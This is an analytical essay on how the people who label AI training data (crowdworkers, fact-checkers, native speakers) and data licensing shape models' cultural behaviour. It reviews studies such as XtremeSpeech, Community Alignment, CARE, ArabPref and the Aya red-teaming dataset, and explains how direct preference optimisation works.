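We can't tell from Gonzalo's account how often this happens, but many of the guidelines had a similar slant. They defined discrimination by the groups that American law protects, which leaves out economic class. In a task on racism, workers were told not to count a plainly antisemitic meme as racist. In another, they had to sort faces into categories such as "African American" and "Latinx or Hispanic", which made little sense to many of the Latin American workers.

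### Why annotators defer to the client

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labelling companies, along with 24 interviews. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia gave freelance work to refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

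In Buenos Aires, annotators took doubtful cases to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then a quality analyst, and finally the client. At both companies, workers were more likely to pass a question upwards than to discuss it among themselves. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and concluded that she "had been wrong all along". When Miceli and colleagues asked people to define quality, they said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

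This held even when the client left the categories open. As a trial for a larger contract, a potential client let the Buenos Aires team choose how to classify vehicles at a petrol station. The team spent much of its effort guessing what the client would like. In a similar project described in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Argentine workers chose the labels but had to use "neutral" Spanish and avoid their own idioms. The two studies may well describe the same company, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

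In Sofia, a client wanted the faces in a set of photographs labelled by sex, age and ethnicity. The ethnic options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no obvious category for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. The project manager said that it was easy and that nobody had asked him about it.

Miceli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. That is plausible, but the interviews were in English, which many of the Sofia workers spoke only to a limited extent, so they may have had doubts they couldn't express. Some workers also found clear instructions a relief, especially when deadlines were short.

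The same chain could easily produce a wrong label for the clock question. A vendor's annotator in Taipei might ask whether a taboo gift counts as harmful, and the client, who doesn't know the custom, might reply that the guideline is about physical safety and that clocks are safe. The annotator would then probably apply that official answer to the next gift taboo too.

Miceli and colleagues recommend documenting whose product a dataset's labels serve, whose reasoning is behind the categories, who resolved discrepancies and who decided whether labels were correct. For the clock label, this would record that the client resolved the discrepancy, so later users would know not to treat the label as a Taiwanese judgement.

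### Sharing the categories with fact-checkers

AI4Dignity, a project led from LMU Munich, gave local people more authority. Its 13 annotators were independent fact-checkers (three in Brazil, four in Germany, four in India and two in Kenya). They helped define the categories, and they gathered and labelled posts and messages from places they already followed online. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents the resulting dataset, XtremeSpeech, which contains 20,297 passages. *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the discussions behind it.

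Fact-checkers chose the passages and so brought in material that a keyword search run from Munich would probably have missed. One Kenyan example is *Jorabuon*, a word some Luo speakers use for Kikuyu people that likens them to Irish potatoes. According to a fact-checker, Luos use it so that Kikuyus won't know they are being talked about.

The researchers chose the subject, extreme speech, and proposed three labels. Derogatory speech crosses the boundaries of civility but can usually stay online. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group. Dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm such as deportation or violence. Exclusionary and dangerous posts should generally be removed. The dataset has no neutral passages, so every label is a judgement of how bad a passage is.

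The researchers also proposed a list of target groups, which the fact-checkers tried to change.

| Request | Country | Outcome | Share of that country's target-group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "women" | Brazil | Added | 42% |
| Add "large ethnic groups" | Kenya | Added | 45% |
| Separate refugees from immigrants | Germany | Not done during the project | 44% for "immigrants" |

Both additions became the most common target in their country. Without them, these passages would have ended up under "any other" or in a category that didn't fit. Germany's most common target, by contrast, is a category its own fact-checkers considered too broad. They said Germans usually welcome immigrants, at least for economic reasons, but treat refugees as unwanted.

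#### Who counts as a minority

The Kenyan change began with a disagreement about how to label the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who make up about 17% and 13% of the population and held political power at the time. One fact-checker had labelled them ethnic minorities, because political disputes often set them against everyone else, while the other had labelled them indigenous groups. After several discussions the fact-checkers agreed on "large ethnic groups", and the project had more than half of the Kenyan passages relabelled.

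An Indian fact-checker asked whether online attacks on right-wing supporters in the southern state of Kerala counted as exclusionary speech against a minority. Right-wing supporters are a numerical minority there, and members of the communist party often attack them online. The researchers immediately said no. They said that being outnumbered in one region didn't entitle a group to protection, and that the fact-checker should consider the dehumanising language that right-wing groups spread.

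The result is defensible, since the definition of exclusionary speech protects groups based on attributes such as ethnicity, religion and gender, and political opinion isn't an obvious fit. But the researchers' reply relied on their view of the group's politics. Someone also has to decide whether an attack on right-wing Hindus in Kerala targets their politics, their religion or both. In this project the researchers made the final decision on such questions, whereas the two Kenyans settled theirs by agreement.

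Local fact-checkers sometimes needed one another's help to recognize hostile language. One Indian participant saw nothing hostile in the Hindi phrase *ke naam par* ("in the name of"), but another explained that people use it to mock members of oppressed castes for taking reserved jobs and university places.

### Agreement and transfer between countries

A second fact-checker from the same country relabelled about half of the passages without seeing the first fact-checker's labels. The table shows their chance-corrected agreement on how bad a passage was (alpha) and whom it targeted (kappa).

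| | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 5,109 | 4,999 | 5,008 | 5,181 | 20,297 |
| Labelled dangerous | 4% | 0.3% | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| Same severity label | 86% | 68% | 40% | 58% | 63% |
| Alpha for severity | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Kappa for target | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Fact-checkers in India agreed closely on who was being attacked, but their agreement on how serious the attack was hardly exceeded chance. Raw agreement in Brazil looks high mainly because 93% of the passages there were derogatory. Helping to write the definitions didn't lead people to apply them in the same way. Maronikolakis and colleagues point out that other hate speech datasets have similarly low agreement scores, and that theirs lacks neutral posts, which are the easiest to agree on.

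Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the low number of dangerous passages from Germany (16) to the country's stricter regulation of speech. But a passage counted as dangerous only if it met five conditions, including that the speaker had a lot of influence over the audience. For data protection reasons, the project had told fact-checkers not to record who had posted a passage, and a German fact-checker asked how they could call something dangerous without knowing about the sender. The German team was cautious about the label, while the Indian team used it for more than a quarter of its passages. Some of the gap between the two countries may therefore come from how strictly each team read the definition.

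This matters for the transfer results. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a separate version of the same multilingual model on each country's labels and tested it on the other countries' data. The table shows the percentage of dangerous passages that each version identified. It omits tests on Germany, which had too few dangerous passages for the results to be useful.

| Trained on | Tested on Brazil | Tested on India | Tested on Kenya |
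|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Germany | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| India | 11% | 81% | 6% |
| Kenya | 10% | 29% | 49% |

Every model that could recognise dangerous speech in data from its own country did much worse on data from other countries. Maronikolakis and colleagues conclude that recognising extreme speech depends on social and cultural knowledge. That probably explains part of the drop, but the German model was trained on hardly any examples of dangerous speech, and the Brazilian model labelled every foreign passage derogatory, which would have worked well on Brazilian data.

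India and Kenya make a fairer comparison. The researchers repeated the test with only the English passages from those two countries to remove the difference in language. The model trained on data from India identified none of Kenya's dangerous passages, while the model trained on data from Kenya identified 75% of them. However, the India model also missed all of India's dangerous passages. On a second set of passages, it identified half of India's dangerous passages and none of Kenya's, which is better evidence of a national difference. Even then, the fact-checkers' different thresholds could be a cause, as well as culture.

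Udupa and colleagues also ran 17,957 of the passages through Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments. Among English passages that fact-checkers had labelled exclusionary, those from India averaged 51 out of 100 for "identity attack", while those from Kenya averaged 21. Google's categories don't match the project's exactly, and the Kenyan fact-checkers may have used the label for milder posts. Still, a moderation system that acted only on high scores would have left up much of what they wanted removed.

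### Control after collection

Fact-checkers had a say in XtremeSpeech's categories, but the paper's six authors all worked at LMU Munich. The Korean partners on Pluralis were authors. Authorship gives people credit and a chance to correct how a paper describes their community, but no control over what a company does with the data afterwards. For that, they need a licence or some other restriction. The licences and restrictions described here mostly cover speech, vocabulary and translations, but they could also cover preference data.

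#### Licences

An ordinary open licence lets anyone use the data, often provided they credit the source. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, uses the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which is of this kind, to encourage wide use. Its creators concede that such licences often fail to address local agency and can undermine community ownership.

*Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, uses the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. The license gives African researchers access with few barriers and requires downstream users to credit the community contributors and return value to them.

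The Esethu licence is more specific about who pays and how the money is spent. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight people. The data is free for research. Companies need a commercial licence, but the fee is waived for African companies, defined as those with headquarters in Africa or whose largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must fund more data in isiXhosa or another African language.

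Rajab and colleagues report no income so far, but project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. A year's income would then come to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the original price. The projected growth must therefore depend on much cheaper recording or another source of money.

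The money would pay for future recording work rather than royalties for the eight speakers. That benefits isiXhosa speakers as a group, but the work might go to people other than those eight.

Somebody must also have the authority to grant a licence. Māori have a data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024). Identifying who could license widely shared knowledge, such as what people in Taiwan know about giving clocks as gifts, is much harder.

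#### Royalties

Karya, the Indian non-profit, promises workers individual royalties. A company representative explained in Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* that Karya backs this promise with its own licence, under which workers keep ownership of the data. These royalties could matter to workers because their employment is temporary. TIME reports that people can earn at most about $1,500 through the app before giving up their place to someone else.

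Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* describes the royalty model as small and its payments as thin. Preference data may be especially hard to resell, since rankings of one AI model's answers lose value as that model becomes outdated, while a recording of spoken Marathi stays useful for years.

#### Gated release and withdrawal

A community can also decide on each request separately. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes datasets in five Ghanaian languages, including culturally protected Twi proverbs, for which commercial users need prior approval. This lets the organisation refuse uses that nobody would have foreseen when writing a licence, but someone has to read the requests, and applicants have to trust that person to be fair.

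The strictest way to control data is not to release it. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its creators didn't release the sentences because they had no African-centred licence that would benefit the contributors. This prevented exploitation, but the speakers got no translation tools from the work.

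Contributors may also want to withdraw their data. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) links the right to request correction or deletion of personal data with "authority to control", one of the CARE principles for Indigenous data. Deletion works best before a developer trains a model on the data, because removing a ranking's influence from a trained model may require retraining, even though the ranking itself can still be deleted from the developer's files. Anonymity is another obstacle, because a project that keeps no link between contributors and their labels can't find the ones to delete.

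All of these arrangements depend on enforcement. If a company trained a chatbot on licensed rankings without permission, the chatbot's answers would show little sign of it. Enforcement was the most notable concern among participants in *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data licensing with disability communities. The study concludes that a licence helps people state their boundaries but doesn't provide the monitoring or money to defend them. A small language organisation would find it hard to sue a large developer, even with an excellent licence.

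### Objections to community control

#### Consultation without influence

A developer can invite local people to a workshop, ignore them, and still advertise the guideline as community-led. Consultation had more effect in AI4Dignity, where two of the fact-checkers' requests changed the data substantially. But "developed with fact-checkers" would be an equally accurate description if the researchers had refused every request, so outsiders also need to know how the researchers responded to those requests.

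Developers could publish the changes people asked for, with the outcome and reason for each, and could involve people before choosing a topic. Karya describes its Samiksha project as a community-led evaluation of AI models and reports collecting over 20,000 real-world queries. That number measures the scale of participation, but not who had the final say. This kind of work is also slow, and *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), a review of testing for less-resourced languages, finds that meaningful community participation has been difficult to sustain at scale.

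#### Intermediaries' own interests

AI4Dignity chose fact-checkers partly for their commitment to social justice, and some were immigrants, LGBTQI+ people or members of targeted castes and ethnic groups. Their backgrounds helped them recognise coded attacks. The project also offered them a way to publicise abuse against fact-checkers. However, a conservative in Kerala might reasonably doubt that they would judge posts about conservatives fairly.

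Clients and platform workers have interests too, so replacing the fact-checkers with them wouldn't produce a neutral panel. It would be more useful to recruit intermediaries from organisations that disagree with one another and to record who made each decision. If one group has a veto, another should be able to appeal its vetoes.

#### Local majorities

A guideline that reflects local opinion may harm people whom the majority dislikes. In Uganda, participants in the *Amplify Initiative* worried about writing prompts on sexual orientation. A local panel there might approve a chatbot answer that degrades gay people. A developer who always deferred to the panel would accept that answer, even though gay Ugandans couldn't safely object to it.

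Appealing to human rights doesn't settle the matter for everyone. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, cite critics who consider human rights intrinsically Western. This criticism has some merit when a foreign company presents its own rules as universal. But it can also make a majority's opinion sound like the whole culture's, when minorities such as gay Ugandans belong to that culture too. The paper also warns of a "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which annotators or guideline writers decide what values a model follows.

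Minorities can also be disadvantaged unintentionally. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that companies tend to recruit male gig workers, who would rate a comment such as "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. Survivors of sexual harassment on the researcher's own team recognised it as part of the wider online harassment of Indian women. Both groups could be equally local, so the developer needs to recruit annotators from among the people a comment targets.

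Local annotators can say what people in a place find offensive, and the developer should record their answers honestly, including the unpleasant ones. How the chatbot should behave is a separate decision, which can include protections that no local vote overrides. XtremeSpeech has a rule of this kind for political speech. It counted attacks on politicians, the state or the established media only as derogatory unless they also targeted a vulnerable group, so that fact-checkers couldn't mark ordinary criticism for removal. Whoever sets such limits has a lot of power and should publish the reasons.

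#### Comparability

Developers also have practical reasons to keep one guideline for every country. If Kenya and Germany each set their own definition of dangerous speech, a difference in a chatbot's failure rates between the two countries may reflect the definitions rather than the chatbot. Local categories also add work, since adding one for Kenya meant relabelling thousands of passages.

A shared guideline makes data comparable only if people apply it the same way, and the German and Indian teams apparently didn't. A developer could keep a short common core, such as whether a response should be blocked, and let each community add categories beneath it. Every team could also label the same small set of translated examples before starting, to reveal differences in their thresholds. Some harms have no equivalent elsewhere, as the uncategorised omens and taboos in PLACES showed, so a country-by-country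 score for them would mean little under any guideline.

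## What the source of the data changes in the trained model

Differences in recruitment or guidelines affect a chatbot's users only if they change the labels and those labels then change the chatbot's answers. Researchers can check the second step by training a model on a set of preferences and comparing its answers before and after. The result depends on who chose between the responses and on which prompts and responses they saw, and most experiments change several of these at once.

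### How one label moves a model

The effect of a single label is easiest to see in direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, used it to make a multilingual model safer. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x)] )

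Training changes the model in whatever way makes L smaller. The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt, such as the question about giving a clock.
- y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred, and y⁻ is the one they rejected.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes response y to prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
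- β is a positive number the developer chooses. A higher value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, so L falls when the preferred response's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

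Suppose β is 0.1 and an annotator preferred the cheerful yes about the clock to the warning. If training makes the yes twice as likely as before and the warning half as likely, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.139, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. If an annotator who knew the taboo had preferred the warning, the same change in the model would make that number −0.139 and raise the loss to 0.765. Training on her label would instead make the warning more likely relative to the yes.

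This holds for any pair. If m is the number inside σ, each training step changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) in proportion to:

β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the probability of response y fastest. Reversing the label swaps y⁺ and y⁻, so the bracket changes sign and the update reverses direction. At the start of training, m is 0 under either label, so the two updates are also equal in size. If seven of ten annotators prefer the yes and three prefer the warning, the three updates for the warning initially cancel three of those for the yes, and the model moves towards the yes by the equivalent of four pairs.

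The formula has no term for the annotator, so in this kind of training an annotator's background can affect the model only through the prompts, the responses offered and the choice between them.

### A label needs something to choose between

If the two responses in a pair are identical, the bracket is zero and the label has no effect. If all four candidate responses recommend the clock and differ only in their advice on wrapping paper, even the best-informed annotator in Tainan can teach the model only about wrapping paper.

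Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens before they built Community Alignment, Meta's preference dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), with each sample matched to the national population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four responses to each.

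In most of these sets, the responses varied along one of two dimensions researchers use to describe differences in the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular-rational ones. The other contrasts "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, with self-expression. Two responses in each set represented opposite ends of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

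Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. For prompts like these, recruiting varied people within a country would have mattered more than choosing the right country. That wouldn't follow for a question about clocks in Taiwan, because the relevant knowledge differs sharply between places.

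The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The 41% figure probably overstates how badly the models served people, because it excludes the times participants chose the ordinary model answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Participants may have liked its clarity or tone rather than its values, but many clearly didn't mind it.

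For annotation, the more important result is how similar a model's answers are. When developers collect preferences, they usually sample several answers independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented answer. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, without naming any particular values, and the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

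To measure the effect on training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and collected candidate responses in three ways. GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the response that best expressed a chosen value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table covers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, and shows how often the judge preferred its answers to the original model's. A figure of 50% means no change.

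| Value the judge favoured | Answers sampled from one model | Answers from 21 models | Four diverse answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

All three columns used the same judge and prompts, so the candidate responses account for most of the difference. Gains were smaller with some other training methods, especially for secular-rational values. GPT-4o also scored the results it helped produce, so the figures measure how well training passed on GPT-4o's choices, not whether people liked the outcome.

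This test involved no human annotators, but it suggests that a developer could recruit excellent local annotators and waste much of their knowledge by showing them near-identical answers. Asking a model for diverse values may not solve the clock problem either, because the model can write a traditional answer and a modern one without mentioning the pun. Annotators also need a way to add what the answers leave out. In an earlier pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe their own answer when none of the options suited them.

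#### The people behind Community Alignment

The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. For the first message in each conversation, annotators chose among three diverse responses and one ordinary one. The instructions told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, which removes some of the pressure to guess which answer the company wants.

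The annotators came through a data-labelling vendor, not through communities. They had to know some English because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked their written explanations in English. In the Indian group, 69% were men and about 82% had a degree or other post-secondary qualification. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. This process could easily have excluded a retired teacher in a Hindi-speaking village, even though the dataset includes Hindi.

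In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on these choices for each of the five countries. They compared the models' answers with survey data and other evidence on personality, values, cultural norms and morality, and reported an average relative improvement of 8.59% over the best alternative they tested. The training data also included another language model's explanations of why a person with a given background might have chosen each response. The improvement therefore comes from both human preferences and that model's generalisations about groups such as Indians or Italians. All the annotators came from the same vendor, so the results can't show what community recruitment would add.

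### What native speakers' ratings add

Guo and colleagues trained on human judgements of cultural questions, using their CARE dataset of 3,490 questions and about 31,700 responses rated by native speakers. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did the main annotation work. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese were workers with degrees and experience abroad. On average, their ratings probably reflect a more international outlook than their neighbours' ratings would.

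The researchers trained four models and tested each on 150 questions per culture, in the local language. GPT-4o compared every answer with a human-written reference and scored it from 1 to 10. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with native annotators' ratings. The table shows the average score before and after direct preference optimisation on CARE.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
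| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, but Mistral's Chinese and Japanese scores barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. Llama doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it started only slightly above Mistral on the Chinese questions yet made the largest gain in the table.

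Better support comes from versions of these models that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text. This training raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69, and CARE's preference pairs then raised it to 6.01, so most of the improvement came from the added text and only a little from the native speakers' ratings. A ranking can make a model more likely to mention the pun about clocks if it has already learned the pun, but ranking is a much less efficient way to teach a model something that was not in its training text.

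#### Native raters or cultural questions?

CARE also beat general-purpose preference data in ten of the twelve combinations of model and language. In the other two, Llama scored 3.88 on the Arabic questions after training on a translated general dataset and 3.87 after training on CARE, and Mistral did slightly better in Chinese with HelpSteer3, a multilingual dataset of human preferences.

The comparison between CARE and other datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators, because the subject matter changed too. HelpSteer3 is the closest match because people labelled it, but it wasn't about culture, so CARE might have done better only because it trained models on the kind of question in the test.

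An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how much the subject matter of preference data can affect the trained model. They trained Llama on equal numbers of preference pairs from CARE about the local culture, foreign cultures, or both. Training on foreign cultures alone gave worse results on local questions, and the mixture gave the best. CARE's own annotators had rated all the pairs, so the choice of questions produced the difference.

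Native speakers also know some subjects much better than others. Guo and colleagues asked them which answers they knew without looking anything up. Across the three cultures, speakers said they knew 87% to 100% of the answers about social norms and everyday common sense, but only 20% to 56% of those about proverbs, slang and other matters of language. Japanese speakers said they knew only 17% of the answers about specific things such as works, places and foods. Local annotators are therefore a good source on whether a present is rude, but developers asking about an obscure festival should also pay for a reference check.

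#### A larger Arabic dataset

Two Arab annotators can't represent the differences between Arab countries. ArabPref, the dataset from *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026), covers all 22 members of the Arab League and distinguishes 200 aspects of life, such as business dress and public affection. On alcohol, its preferred responses range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon.

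ArabPref has 31,060 training pairs, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share. The researchers gathered descriptions from travel blogs, embassy advice and an online database of cultural customs. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, turned these into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour.

A language-services company supplied 40 annotators, two or three per country, who checked the test pairs and 1,984 multiple-choice questions. About 95% lived in their native country. They rejected 15% of the candidate pairs they saw in English. The reported checks didn't cover the training pairs, so local people shaped the test much more than the training. If the training pairs were about as unreliable as the candidates, local annotators would have rejected roughly one in seven of the pairs used to train a model.

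Liang and colleagues also trained models on the Arabic part of CARE, which allows a rough comparison between a few hundred questions with human ratings and thousands of machine-written pairs. The table shows results in Arabic after direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o scored the written answers from 1 to 5. Jais is a model designed for Arabic.

| | Before training | CARE | ArabPref | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
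| Written answers, Llama 8B | 3.15 | 3.30 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| Written answers, Qwen 7B | 3.98 | 4.11 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| Written answers, Jais 7B | 3.54 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.34 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Multiple choice, Jais 7B | 39.4% | 45.6% | 40.2% | 43.1% |

Neither dataset gives consistently better results. ArabPref improved the written answers of Llama and Jais much more than CARE did, but CARE improved Jais's multiple-choice accuracy by six points, while ArabPref improved it by less than one. The datasets differ in topics and response style as well as in human ratings. A fairer test would be to have the annotators clean half of ArabPref's training pairs, and then to compare a model trained on the cleaned pairs with one trained on the original versions of those pairs.

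The differences are also small compared with those between models. GPT-5.4, which received none of this training, answered 75.9% of the Arabic questions correctly. A developer of a small Arabic model might gain more from a better base model than from better preference data, at least on factual questions about customs. Neither study trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether preference data from local annotators would still improve a much stronger model.

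### Prompts from native speakers

An annotator who writes a prompt supplies the x in the formula and may influence a model even if someone else ranks the responses. In an early test from 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues at Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw out harmful answers and to mark each harm as global or local. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, 34% of which concern local harms.

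One local prompt, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao shouldn't receive an education. The Badjao are an indigenous people in the Philippines whom the education system has neglected. An outsider could see that the question is hostile to some group, but probably wouldn't have thought to write it.

People contributed only the prompts to the training data. The researchers took 100 prompts from each language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ model write variations. Two models answered them, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The main training mixture was 15% safety examples and 85% general ones.

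They then trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on prompts about global harms, local harms or both, in six languages. The table shows the share of answers GPT-4 judged harmful after direct preference optimisation, with the reduction from the original model in brackets.

| Tested on | Global prompts only | Local prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local harms | 10.7% (−59%) | 7.6% (−71%) | 10.6% (−60%) |
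| Global harms | 12.2% (−66%) | 8.0% (−78%) | 12.9% (−64%) |

Training on local prompts worked best for both local and global harms. It is less clear why they beat global prompts even on global harms. Perhaps the local prompts were more varied or subtle, so the model couldn't rely on a few alarming words. The advantage of local prompts was much smaller when the researchers trained the model only to imitate preferred answers, so the training method may also have contributed.

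Native speakers wrote all the prompts, including the global ones, so the experiment compares kinds of harm rather than kinds of annotator. It still suggests that prompts requiring local knowledge can be useful well beyond the place they describe.

GPT-4's judgements also need caution, because native speakers who rated a sample of answers found about twice as much harm. They judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, and 30.5% after training with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%. Both found a large improvement, but a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have believed the trained model was much safer than native speakers judged it to be. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between the two as high, at about 80% for the trained model. But when most answers are harmless, a judge can reach that level and still miss many of the harmful ones.

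### Whether annotators' vocabulary reaches the model

Annotators might also pass on their style of English. The best-known example is ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve". In April 2024, the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern suggested that this came from workers in Africa who had rated or written answers, because the word is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

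The mathematics of preference training makes this more plausible than it sounds. Suppose two answers are identical except that one says "delve into" and the other "look at", and annotators pick "delve into" 52% of the time. Readers would hardly notice this slight preference. But if direct preference optimisation ran until it fitted those choices exactly, it would multiply the odds of "delve into" over "look at" by (0.52 ÷ 0.48)^(1/β). With β at 0.05, the value Zhang and colleagues used in most of their runs, that is a factor of about five. Developers usually stop training long before this point, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, a word such as "delve" fits almost any subject, so training could reinforce it across thousands of pairs.

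It is plausible that Nigerian annotators caused the habit, but proving it would require evidence that they rated or wrote many of the answers used to train ChatGPT, that they favoured the word more than other annotators would have, and that the model used it more after that training than before. Public information doesn't establish the first point. The largest national groups in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators were Filipino and Bangladeshi, though annotators for later models may have come from elsewhere.

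Tom Juzek and Zina Ward have examined the other links. Their model comparisons were consistent with human feedback contributing to the overuse of certain words, including "delve", but participants in an online experiment seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In a later experiment that imitated preference collection, people tended to prefer versions of a text that contained overused words. This supports the idea that annotators' tastes can pass into a model, but it doesn't trace "delve" to one country. Annotators anywhere may choose a formal word because it makes an answer look more careful.

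Ranking also limits what annotators can teach a model. They can reward "delve" only if a model has already written it, whereas people who write example answers can introduce their own words. A developer who wants a chatbot to write natural Nigerian Pidgin would therefore do better to pay Pidgin speakers to write answers than to have them rank a model's stiff ones.

Many projects remove annotators' own language before training begins. In the Aya red-teaming project, annotators wrote Hindi prompts in the Latin alphabet, and the researchers converted them into Hindi script with Google Translate. ArabPref uses Modern Standard Arabic, so it can't show whether the everyday speech of Tunisians or Omanis would carry over into the trained model. Neither project was designed to study dialect, so the lack of evidence from them is little guide to how strongly dialect would affect a model.

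### Different raters for the same material

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing only the raters. Its raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person rated five model answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the answers came from the same pool of 1,761.

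Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

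| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | About 5 points higher |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | About 5 points higher |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | About 3.5 points lower |

The differences are modest but statistically reliable. They are good evidence that changing who rates the answers can change the model, but they don't show that one group's ratings are better. A group that already considers most answers emotionally aware leaves less for training to correct, which may explain why the models trained on its ratings scored lower. GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness may also be closer to some groups' judgments than to others'. The researchers would have to ask Black users to find out whether they prefer the model trained on Black participants'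 ratings.

Each answer received about three ratings, so two groups often rated different answers from the same pool. Chance differences between those answers could account for some of the effect. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than a majority vote did.

### A direct comparison of the two sources

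That study recruited every participant through Prolific, so it compares demographic groups within one platform. None of the studies described here trains the same model twice on the same prompts and responses, once with labels from platform crowdworkers and once with labels from local community annotators. They therefore can't show how much a model's cultural behaviour depends on which group supplied the labels.

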